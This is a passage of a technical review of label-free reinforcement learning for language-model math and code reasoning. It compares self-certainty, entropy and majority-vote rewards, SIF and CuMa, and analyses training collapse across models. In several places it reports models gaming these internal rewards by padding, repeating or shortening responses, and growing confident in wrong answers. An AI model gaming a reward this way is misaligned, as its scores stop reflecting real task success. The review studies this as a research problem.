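| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

The paper concludes that accuracy rises at first and then falls below its starting point. This happened under self-certainty on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, but Qwen3-4B had already lost accuracy by step 20 with the same reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had previously been trained on a lot of mathematics, was still improving under self-certainty at step 80. The two Qwen3 models also finished well above their starting accuracy in the entropy runs.

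A count of Qwen2.5-3B's responses on MATH-500 reveals where the early gain came from. Before training, 291 responses reached the right answer, but only 260 of those presented it in the required format. After 20 steps of training, 289 were right and 288 were in the right format. The model had learned to present its answers properly and solved no more problems than before. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The paper gives 235, but that is its count of wrong answers, and 261 fits the 52.6% score.)

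*No Free Lunch* attributes the later decline to the model's reduced use of 14 linking words, among them "but", "however", "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These words tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so a reward for confidence discourages them. Under self-certainty, their share of Qwen3-1.7B's text fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps. At first the drop helped, because the original model often reached the right answer and then kept rechecking until it hit the length limit. Later it did harm. On one polynomial problem, Qwen3-1.7B at step 80 of entropy training added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, wrote −5 instead of −13, and answered without checking.

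This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Qwen3-4B, the share of linking words stopped falling after step 20, but accuracy under self-certainty dropped another five points. Qwen2.5-3B hardly used these words to begin with. No experiment tested whether restoring the words would bring accuracy back.

The paper also offers a mathematical reason why confidence rewards reduce entropy. In a simplified model of training,

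change in entropy ≈ −(step size) × covariance(log-probability, advantage).

If the reward is the log-probability, more likely solutions get higher advantages, so the covariance is positive and entropy must fall. The proof for self-certainty is less relevant to Intuitor because it covers adjusting the probabilities to raise the score directly, whereas Intuitor treats each score as fixed and makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two, accuracy rose and then collapsed under direct optimization, while Intuitor stayed stable. Still, entropy fell steadily under all three rewards in the *No Free Lunch* experiments.

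### Programming: from 7,300 tokens to about 1,000

Two Intuitor researchers later helped test confidence rewards on programming problems, where voting is hard to apply. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, on 6,753 programming problems. Each step used 64 problems and 16 rollouts, with no KL penalty. Besides the three rewards above, the paper tested probability disparity, the average gap in probability between the two most probable tokens.

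At step 10, responses averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens under the four confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO with ground-truth rewards. Words associated with reasoning appeared less than half as often, and repetition increased. The next table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench. For comparison, ground-truth training reached 15.4% at step 100.

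| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) | 61% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) | 84% |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) | 92% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) | 89% |

The higher retention figures are misleading. Jin and colleagues report that the last three runs ended with almost no entropy and responses of at least 8,000 tokens, near the 8,192-token limit. These responses match the padded solution in the example, whereas the self-certainty run ended in the short form, at around 600 tokens. The published figures do not explain how the three runs went from short responses at step 100 to very long ones about 50 steps later. Runs with the same three rewards but 8 or 12 rollouts per problem ended in short responses instead.

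A KL penalty slowed the collapse under self-certainty but did not prevent it. Making three updates on each batch of rollouts made the collapse happen sooner, although the same change, combined with looser clipping, raised the score from ground-truth training to 17.7%. The comparison with random rewards is stronger evidence against confidence rewards. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 16,000-token limit, random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, and the best confidence reward gave 14.5%.

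Qwen3-4B was an exception. It reached 41.5% on the same benchmark with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% under ground-truth rewards, and kept this lead through step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid severe collapse. Size alone cannot explain the exception, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder did collapse. The choice of model alone cannot explain it either, because *No Free Lunch* reports that Qwen3-4B lost accuracy under self-certainty in mathematics.

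A confidence reward might still be useful as a warm-up before training with ground-truth rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor for one pass and then with ground-truth rewards for another, and reached 67.2% on MATH-500, against 64.4% for two passes with ground-truth rewards. Jin and colleagues found no such benefit in programming. Switching to ground-truth rewards after 50 steps of self-certainty gave 15.1%, about the same as using ground-truth rewards from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%, because by then the rollouts had become too alike for GRPO to learn much from them.

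### What happens to long reasoning

Confidence rewards do not always shorten responses. Intuitor lengthened the fairly brief responses of Qwen2.5-3B, and accuracy also improved. The programming model started with thousands of tokens of deliberation and lost most of them. These results would be consistent if training removes uncertain passages from a model that writes many of them and adds confident explanation when a model writes little.

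Losing those passages hurts accuracy on hard problems. In the programming experiments, doubling the response limit to 16,000 tokens raised the ground-truth model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.2% to 28.6% at step 80. Models trained on confidence eventually got no benefit from the higher limit because they had learned to stop early. The *No Free Lunch* results suggest a similar problem. Under the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500, where responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480. A tight limit favors a model that finishes quickly. The AIME drop amounts to only about five problems, so it is suggestive at best.

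A longer response doesn't prove that a model is reasoning, either. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) compares two checkpoints of an Intuitor run on a problem about the divisors of 284. The earlier one answered correctly in 2,691 tokens. The later one used 3,641 tokens and computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list of divisors. It then went over the incomplete list again and got the wrong answer, with higher self-certainty than before.

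There is little evidence on whether confidence rewards work for agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools and reacting to the results. Jin and colleagues describe research on this for programming agents as limited, and their own tests used only self-contained problems. Confidence rewards could be useful for programming agents because real software rarely has complete tests. But they could also discourage an agent from looking things up or running tests, since an unexpected result might lower its confidence.

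### How a rare wrong answer can win

Lu and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which rewarding self-certainty first improves accuracy and then destroys it. The first token of a solution selects one of three branches. Initially, the model picks a poor branch with probability 0.80, the correct branch with probability 0.19 and a confidently wrong branch with probability 0.01. The confidence that follows is lowest on the poor branch and highest on the confidently wrong one. If d is 0, 1 or 2 for the three branches in that order, then after an amount of training θ each branch has a probability proportional to

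starting probability × e^(dθ).

| Training, θ | Poor branch | Correct branch | Confidently wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The correct branch gains at first because it is more confident than the usual mistake. It peaks at about 0.52 and then loses to an error that was almost absent at the start. A confidence reward can therefore promote an answer that would never have won a vote, while the risk with majority voting is that it reinforces whichever answer is already common. The model omits the KL penalty and was built to demonstrate this reversal, so it proves that the reversal is possible but not that it explains every collapse.

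The same thing can happen in real runs. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

### Comparing certainty profiles

Their remedy, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), keeps self-certainty but does not reduce it to one average. Lu and colleagues had noticed that rewarding only the most certain tokens in a solution gave quick gains and a steep decline, while rewarding the least certain ones preserved more of the improvement. SIF therefore compares solutions across the whole range:

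1. It sorts the tokens of each rollout from most to least certain.
2. It takes ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly over this ranking, and averages the self-certainty in each.
3. One rollout beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A rollout earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise.

In a group of eight, a rollout must beat six of the other seven, so at most two can earn a reward. If no rollout earns one, the problem contributes nothing to the update. SIF also excludes rollouts shorter than 550 tokens, which removes the direct reward for very short text. Padding a rollout with confident repetition becomes less effective, because a few very certain passages can win only a few windows.

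Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH for 115 steps, with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per step, and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, measured at the best checkpoint for Intuitor and the ground-truth runs and at the end of training for SIF.

| Model | Before | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Ground truth, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
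| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF retained at least 97% of its best checkpoint's accuracy on all three models. In separate 80-step runs that trained on the unlabeled test questions, it raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 13.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 6.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

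Simpler changes to Intuitor did not work as well as SIF. Giving a reward of 1 to the two rollouts with the highest average self-certainty took Qwen3-1.7B to 75.9% on MATH at step 20, but accuracy ended at 6.1%. Discarding 40% of rollouts at random only slowed the decline, and accuracy ended at 15.1%. In another comparison, the 550-token minimum alone gave a final accuracy of 65.2%, against 62.7% for Intuitor and 72.7% for SIF. Comparing profiles therefore seems to matter, not just making fewer updates or banning short responses.

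SIF clearly outlasted Intuitor under the same conditions, but 115 steps covered only 7,360 problems. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on DAPO was still near its peak at that point, and He and colleagues' most stable run covered almost nine times as many problems before it failed. Accuracy on the training problems had also already declined slightly under SIF, from 75.2% in the middle of one run to 71.1% at the end.

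## Five internal rewards trained until they failed

Most runs described so far used one or two rewards and stopped within a few hundred steps. He et al. compared five internal rewards on the same model and the same problems, tuned each separately, then extended training until it failed. Their experiments are the main evidence that collapse is a general property of internal rewards rather than a defect of particular methods.

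### One model and one problem set

The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. It trained on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 problems that Shafayat and colleagues also used. Each GRPO step covered 64 problems with 8 rollouts each, so one pass through the set took about 270 steps. The default setup had no KL penalty. Most runs lasted a single pass.

The five rewards were the majority vote, self-certainty, low token entropy, average log-probability (which the paper calls trajectory-level entropy) and the probability of the whole solution.

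The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with accuracy averaged over 32 solutions per problem. All three are hard for such a small model. In the main comparison, its accuracy stayed below roughly 10% on AIME 2024 and 5% on AIME 2025, and ranged from about 24% to 36% on AMC. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a change of three points is about one problem. The AMC scores and the reward accuracy on the training problems are better guides to how training went.

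### An early match with the answer key

At first, majority-vote training matched or beat ground-truth training on all three tests. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

Entropy also dropped faster under majority voting than with the answer key. One likely reason is that the answer key produces no update on a problem the model never solves, because every rollout earns 0. A majority vote produces an update whenever the rollouts disagree, even if all of them are wrong. On a difficult problem set, majority voting therefore produces many more updates that push the model toward the answers it already gives most often, which helps while those answers are mostly correct.

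The decline within one pass was moderate. In a separate measurement with the default settings, reward accuracy fell below 1% at step 280, just after the first pass. Nearly every rollout must have agreed with a wrong majority answer for accuracy to be that low.

### What tuning changed

He and colleagues varied four settings, one at a time. The first was the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09, and a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 0.76 and 0.24. The second was the mini-batch size, which determines how many times the model is updated on each batch of 64 problems. A mini-batch of 64 means one update, and a mini-batch of 1 means 64. The other two settings were the KL penalty and the number of rollouts per problem.

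| Setting | Values | Majority vote | Entropy, log-probability and probability rewards | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 best overall; 1.2 steadier, with a lower peak | 1.2 delayed collapse | 1.0 best; 1.2 lowered accuracy |
| Mini-batch size | 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 | collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 | larger sizes lasted longer | little effect |
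| KL penalty | none, 0.005 | delayed collapse by about 40 steps | did not prevent collapse | little effect |
| Rollouts | 4, 8, 16, 32 | collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; none in one pass at 4 or 8 | earlier collapse at 16 and 32 | little effect |

Mini-batch size made the biggest difference, which the paper attributes to stale rewards. With a mini-batch of 1, the model has already changed 63 times by the time it learns from the last problem in the batch, so the votes no longer reflect its current answers. But the learning rate was the same for every mini-batch size, so the smallest size also moved the model much further per step. Twenty steps at that size contain 1,280 updates, whereas 280 steps at the default size contain 280. The experiment does not separate the effect of staleness from the effect of more updates.

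The result for rollouts is more surprising, since a larger vote measures the model's preferences more accurately. Wang and colleagues' analysis implies that this accuracy is a problem because it rewards the dominant answer more consistently, even when that answer is wrong. Larger groups also keep producing updates for longer, because a group produces no update when it is unanimous, and larger groups are unanimous less often. When 95% of a model's solutions agree, a group of 8 is unanimous 66% of the time, compared with 19% for a group of 32.

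This may help explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy decline so early on the same problem set. They used 32 rollouts, and accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The 32-rollout run here collapsed within 180 steps, or about 11,500 problems.

Finally, He and colleagues combined the settings that had helped and trained for longer. Training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This is the paper's most important result on long training, but they describe it in only a couple of sentences. They do not name the reward, list the settings, show the curve or say how many times they repeated the run.

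Those details matter because the settings they recommend for majority voting (a temperature of 1.0, a mini-batch of 64, 8 rollouts and no KL penalty) are the defaults, under which reward accuracy fell below 1% at step 280. Something else must account for the other 700 or so steps, perhaps a different reward or a different criterion for collapse.

The starting model and engineering choices both affect when collapse occurs. In the tuning results for one model, engineering choices moved the collapse from within 20 steps to around 1,000. This fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which states that the starting model determines when collapse occurs, "rather than engineering choices".

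### Slow decline, brevity and repetition

The five rewards failed in different ways, even with settings tuned separately for each. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short responses, while the two rewards based on averages (token entropy and average log-probability) led to repetition. Shortening and padding also raise scores in the two-token example above. In the mini-batch experiments, responses under the token-entropy reward grew to roughly 6,000 tokens, close to the limit of 7,168.

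He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over the length of the solution would probably reduce the bias toward short answers. But that average is another of their five rewards, and one of the two that ended in repetition. Correcting for length stops the model from earning a high reward just by answering briefly, but lets it earn one just by repeating itself.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass. Majority voting compares only final answers, so shortening or padding a solution does not directly increase the reward. According to the paper, self-certainty declined slowly because it compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which is less aggressive than rewarding probability directly.

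Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts hardly affected self-certainty, but it also brought little improvement. Its AIME 2024 scores in those tests stayed between about 3.5% and 6%. A run that barely improves does not count as stable under the definition used here, however long it lasts.

Self-certainty is not reliably harmless either. Lu and colleagues saw Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fall to zero by step 80, and Joarder and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from step 200 onward. Both the models and the training problems differed from those in He's experiments, so it is unclear which difference made self-certainty so much safer there.

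### Training on one problem at a time

To see how the rewards affect individual problems, He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They used average log-probability as the reward and trained with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Each copy made 100 passes over its problem, with 8 rollouts per pass.

After each pass, they checked whether the model's greedy answer was correct and whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct. The greedy answer is the one the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token.

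On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident in the greedy answer it already had, right or wrong. On the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. With so few problems, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

On both problems that the model corrected, its highest-reward rollout was usually correct from early on, even though its greedy answer was wrong, so it did not have to discover anything new. Suppose, for example, that the first token leads to a wrong solution with probability 0.55 and to a correct one with probability 0.45. The next nine tokens each have probability 0.60 on the wrong path and 0.95 on the correct path. Greedy decoding takes the wrong path because its first token is more likely. But the average log-probability is −0.52 for the wrong solution and −0.13 for the correct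 one, so training favors the correct one. The greedy answer switches once the probability of the correct solution's first token passes 0.50.

On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong, and the model gradually lost its correct answer.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and again trained a separate copy of the model on each. Every copy became more confident in its mistakes on the problem it was trained on. Yet the greedy answers to two problems not used in training went from wrong to right.

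The two test problems were the same two whose answers had become correct in the earlier experiment, and the model already tended to be most confident when it solved them correctly. Training on an unrelated problem seems to have strengthened a general preference for confident solutions, which was enough to change the greedy answer. The experiment shows that sharpening spreads from one problem to another, but not how often this helps, because the researchers chose two problems on which more confidence was likely to help.

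The same spread could do harm on a larger scale. If updates on one problem affect the answers to others, a model trained on thousands of problems can develop a shared pattern of answering that training on any single problem would not have produced.

### From 32 problems to 16,384

The next experiment varied the number of different problems while keeping the amount of training constant. He and colleagues drew six random subsets of DAPO-17k and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each with majority voting. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, or 19,200 counting repeats.

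| Different problems | Passes in 600 steps | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | 3 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | 3 | stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | 3 | collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | 1 | collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | 1 | collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | 1 | collapse |

In all three seeds, training collapsed on 512 problems but not on 32. The number of steps was the same, so the length of training cannot explain the difference. Repetition cannot explain the collapse either, because the stable runs repeated their problems most.

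When the model trained on 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1 while true accuracy on those problems stayed high. Nearly all sampled answers then matched the majority, which left little to learn from, as in Shafayat and colleagues' run on 30 problems. Most of the 600 steps therefore probably changed the model very little.

The paper's explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model locally, while training on a large set shifts its behavior as a whole. To test this, the researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model. After 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits the explanation but does not establish causation. A model that collapses moves away from its starting point by definition, so the larger divergence may be a result of the collapse. They also measured each run's divergence on its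 own training problems, so the two figures do not compare behavior on the same problems.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) points out that a theory of sharpening on single problems cannot explain why the number of problems matters. Ding proposes a mechanism based on the parameters that problems share.

The threshold between 128 and 512 applies to one model and one source of problems. With other models, Shafayat and colleagues' run on 919 problems and two of Wang and colleagues' runs on 1,351 questions did not collapse.

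A comparison of four complete training sets is harder to interpret because the larger sets also meant longer training. A pass through 40,000 problems takes 625 steps, compared with 125 for 8,000. In single passes, the runs on sets of about 40,000 and 56,000 problems showed clear signs of collapse, while those on MATH and DAPO-17k were still steady or improving.

Test-time training uses small sets of problems. When the researchers trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 for 600 steps, accuracy on AMC rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. In a run on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. The researchers' conclusion that test-time training is a safe use of internal rewards is too broad, because all four methods Wang and colleagues tried on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 collapsed with a weak model.

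### Thirty-two wrong majorities

Perhaps training on the small sets stayed stable only because enough of their majority answers were correct. To test this, He and colleagues built a set of 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. They sampled 64 solutions to each DAPO problem and kept problems on which a wrong answer won more than 40% of the votes. With a share that high, the smaller votes during training, which used 8 rollouts each, were unlikely to select a correct answer often.

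Early in training, one or two of the 32 votes still picked the right answer at some steps, but none did after step 100. The rollouts increasingly agreed, so the model was becoming more certain of 32 wrong answers. Yet its scores on other problems rose slightly over the 200 steps, staying between about 4% and 6% on AIME 2024 and between about 33% and 37.5% on AMC 2023.

The run rules out one simple explanation of collapse, that wrong pseudo-labels are enough to ruin a model's general ability. It is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from them, because the AIME gain is only about half a problem. Sharpening could have produced that gain by making the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, as in the single-problem experiment. Ding also notes that even random rewards can help some base models, so higher test scores do not prove that a reward contained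 useful information.

Measured by accuracy on the 32 training problems themselves, the run failed completely. People use test-time training to get correct answers to those problems, so a wrong majority answer would defeat the purpose even if the model did slightly better on others.

### Is the limitation fundamental?

He et al. argue that tuning cannot remove the limit, because a reward that comes entirely from the model cannot consistently improve the model beyond what it already knows.

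This is a reasonable argument that improvement will stop, but it does not explain why performance would then collapse. A model could reach the limit of what it can learn from its own judgments and stay there, as the 32-problem runs did. Luo and colleagues' ground-truth baseline also stopped improving without losing its gains. The sharpening theorem does not explain the collapse either, since it describes one problem at a time and predicts only that the majority answer will take over.

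The ceiling is also higher than the accuracy of the model's original majority answers. In the paper's appendix, a majority vote among 1,024 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.8% before TTRL, while single solutions score 68.1% afterward. (The text identifies the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches Zuo and colleagues' result on AMC.) The model's existing abilities must therefore include some that do not show up in the initial vote, which makes the ceiling difficult to locate in advance.

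The claim that collapse is inevitable therefore rests on the experiments. They are strong evidence that the problem isn't one badly chosen setting. Five rewards had trouble, and no temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty or rollout count fixed the three that failed fastest. But the paper says that "nearly all" settings eventually degraded, not all of them. Self-certainty did not collapse in the one-pass tuning runs, and neither did majority voting with 4 or 8 rollouts. For these two rewards, the best of the five, the evidence of eventual failure comes from longer runs, including the poorly documented one of about 1,000 steps.

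The researchers also left several obvious remedies untested. They tried only one strength of KL penalty, did not vary the learning rate, and did not add a term that directly preserves entropy. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters but did the detailed tuning only on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. All the long runs in this part of their work were on mathematics.

They also did not combine rewards, which is a significant omission because their results show that different rewards fail in different ways. Padding can raise a confidence score but not a majority-vote reward, so adding a second reward might block the easiest way to score high. But all five rewards favor answers the model already prefers, and a combination could share that weakness. Joarder and colleagues found that combining two rewards extended the useful part of training by only about 60 steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter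 model. Accuracy held to step 340 only when they added a penalty on falling entropy.

A convincing counterexample would use a training set of well over 512 problems, ideally DAPO-17k with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and continue training well past 64,000 problems. It would report results from the final checkpoint, since choosing the best one requires correct answers, and test the model on problems outside the training set. It would also repeat the run with several seeds to show that the result was not luck. At the end of training, rollouts for the same problem should still sometimes reach different answers. Otherwise, training may have stayed stable only because the model had stopped learning.

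Wang and colleagues' two successful runs were long enough to meet this standard, but their training questions also served as the test.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tests a newer candidate, a label-free method called outcome-masked GRPO, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model used in He's main experiments. It reports that accuracy rose from 53.0% to a peak of 64.4% and finished at 63.7%, or 98.9% of the peak. Three comparison runs, which took their rewards from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps, all collapsed within 30 to 40 steps. Outlasting them is weak evidence of long-term stability. The method would overturn the claim of inevitable collapse only if its accuracy held beyond the roughly 1,000 steps at which He's most stable run failed.

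## How much depends on the starting model

An internal reward pushes a model toward the answers it already gives most often, so the result depends on how often those answers are right. This can differ between models with the same average accuracy. Suppose two models each average 45% on ten problems. The first gives the correct answer 60% of the time on seven problems and 10% of the time on the other three, where some wrong answer is more common. The second gives the correct answer 65% of the time on two problems and 40% of the time on the other eight, where one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time. If training makes each model always give its most common answer, the first rises to 70% and the second falls to 20%.

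The reward works, in other words, while confidence tracks correctness. How well it does so varies widely between models.

### The same training on different models

He et al. trained four models on DAPO-17k with the majority-vote reward. Two were base models, which had only learned to predict text. The other two had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

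| Model | Starting point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base | reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fine-tuned | reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | fine-tuned | improved, then collapsed later than the base model |

Fine-tuning helped in both families, but the kind of fine-tuning mattered. In a wider comparison of 11 models, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B did no better than the base model, and by step 180 both models' rollouts agreed almost completely. The Qwen models with extra training in mathematics or long reasoning kept the majority-vote reward between 0.3 and 0.6. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned version lasted longest.

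He et al. conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable than Llama models. However, the Llama models in the table are more than five times as large, and within each family the larger model failed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker, a Llama model with further training in mathematics, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. Size may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between families.

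Model size is not a reliable guide either. Joarder and colleagues trained four Qwen models with Intuitor on the same problems and tested them on GSM8K.

| Model | Best accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.9% (step 40) | 0% from step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.5% (step 40) | 0% at step 340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% (step 20) | 0% from step 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 76.0% (step 40) | 61.5% at step 200 |

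The middle-sized Qwen2.5 model lasted longest. The newer Qwen3 model declined slowly, while the largest model failed abruptly. Each row is a single run, so small differences in timing mean little, but the difference between total failure at step 100 and a moderate decline at step 200 is large.

### Model Collapse Step

He et al. measure these differences with the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. They propose it as a way to decide, using little compute, which base model is worth training with ground-truth rewards.

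Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that stayed stable longer when trained with majority voting also gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of ground-truth training. The length of stable training correlated more strongly with these gains than a predictor based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. Pass@k is also of little use for multiple-choice questions, because with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time.

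To save time, the researchers sped up the collapse by using a mini-batch size of 1. The seven models then failed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Three failed within 22 steps and four lasted more than 100, and the gap between these two groups could account for much of the correlation. The measure looks useful for rejecting a poor candidate, but seven models are too few to show that a model lasting 195 steps is a better choice than one lasting 172.

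The seven runs total 662 steps. At 32 problems per step, 8 rollouts per problem and 7,000 tokens per rollout, they use 1.19 billion tokens, a 5.6-fold reduction from the 6.66 billion for training all seven models with ground-truth rewards. The default batch elsewhere in the paper is 64 problems. If these runs used it too, they would use 2.37 billion tokens, and the reduction would be 2.8-fold.

He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key. A few hundred labeled problems might be enough, which would still take little work. Agreement between rollouts is a poor substitute, because it also approached 100% in the healthy run on 32 problems.

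The 1% threshold also detects only one kind of failure. A model that loses its ability and gives scattered wrong answers keeps a high reward accuracy through lucky hits, so the measure misses the collapse.

### When the model is too weak to vote

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of four sizes in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent. CuMa is their method.

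| Model size | Before | TTRL | Intuitor | CuMa | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 |

TTRL did nearly as well as training with the answer key on the three larger models, but the smallest, with 0.5B parameters, collapsed. Early in training, the small model's groups of rollouts often contained no correct answer, so the majority answer had to be wrong. Harder training problems made this worse. Training stayed stable on the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels but came close to collapse once the training set included level 4.

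CuMa, by Roy and colleagues, uses majority voting but starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. It also skips any problem on which no answer appears at least twice. Without that rule, if eight rollouts give eight different answers, an arbitrary one becomes the pseudo-label and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. CuMa also uses a language model to write extra training problems of known difficulty, so part of the improvement may come from better data.

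These results fit the worked example at the start of this section better than they fit any rule about model size. They depend on how often the model's preferred answer is right on its training problems. An operator can raise that rate by choosing a stronger model or easier problems, but very easy problems leave the model little to learn.

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) found a similar divide among stronger models. It tried five internal rewards on DAPO-17k, including summed entropy, average entropy and a length penalty. One reward, which was higher for longer responses, failed on every model. The next table shows accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks for the two best of the other four.

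| Model | Before | Length penalty | Summed entropy | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | collapsed | collapsed | 26.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the first steps under all five rewards. The distilled Llama model improved briefly and then collapsed. The Qwen3 models also collapsed eventually. Their scores come from the best checkpoint, which Zhang and colleagues picked using validation problems with known answers. The table therefore shows how much a model can gain before it fails, but not how long the gain lasts.

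Zhang and colleagues also offer a geometric account of the failures. They sort tokens into three groups by entropy, plot the average entropy of each group during training, and measure the volume that the resulting path encloses. The volume was only 0.006 when Qwen3-8B failed under the reward for longer responses, but 8.125 when the Llama model failed under summed entropy. Successful runs fell between these values. But the researchers cut off successful runs at their best checkpoint and followed failed runs until accuracy reached zero, so part of the difference is that only the failed runs' paths include a collapse.

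### Gains from format and length

Early gains can be large without the model learning any new mathematics. Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.7% on GSM8K when Joarder and colleagues required the final answer in a box and gave no worked examples in the prompt. Roy and colleagues measured 55.3% for the same model on the same benchmark with their own test setup. The low score in the first setup therefore comes mainly from trouble with the format.

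Training fixes that quickly. In Joarder and colleagues' setup, ground-truth rewards took the model to 66.5% within 20 steps. Intuitor peaked at 72.9%, a gain of 71 points over the 1.7% baseline but only about 18 over the 55.3% one. The 1.5B row in Roy and colleagues' table probably has the same explanation, since a model three times the size of the 0.5B one is unlikely to know less mathematics. Learning the format helps, but only once, so a steep early rise is not evidence that training will keep working.

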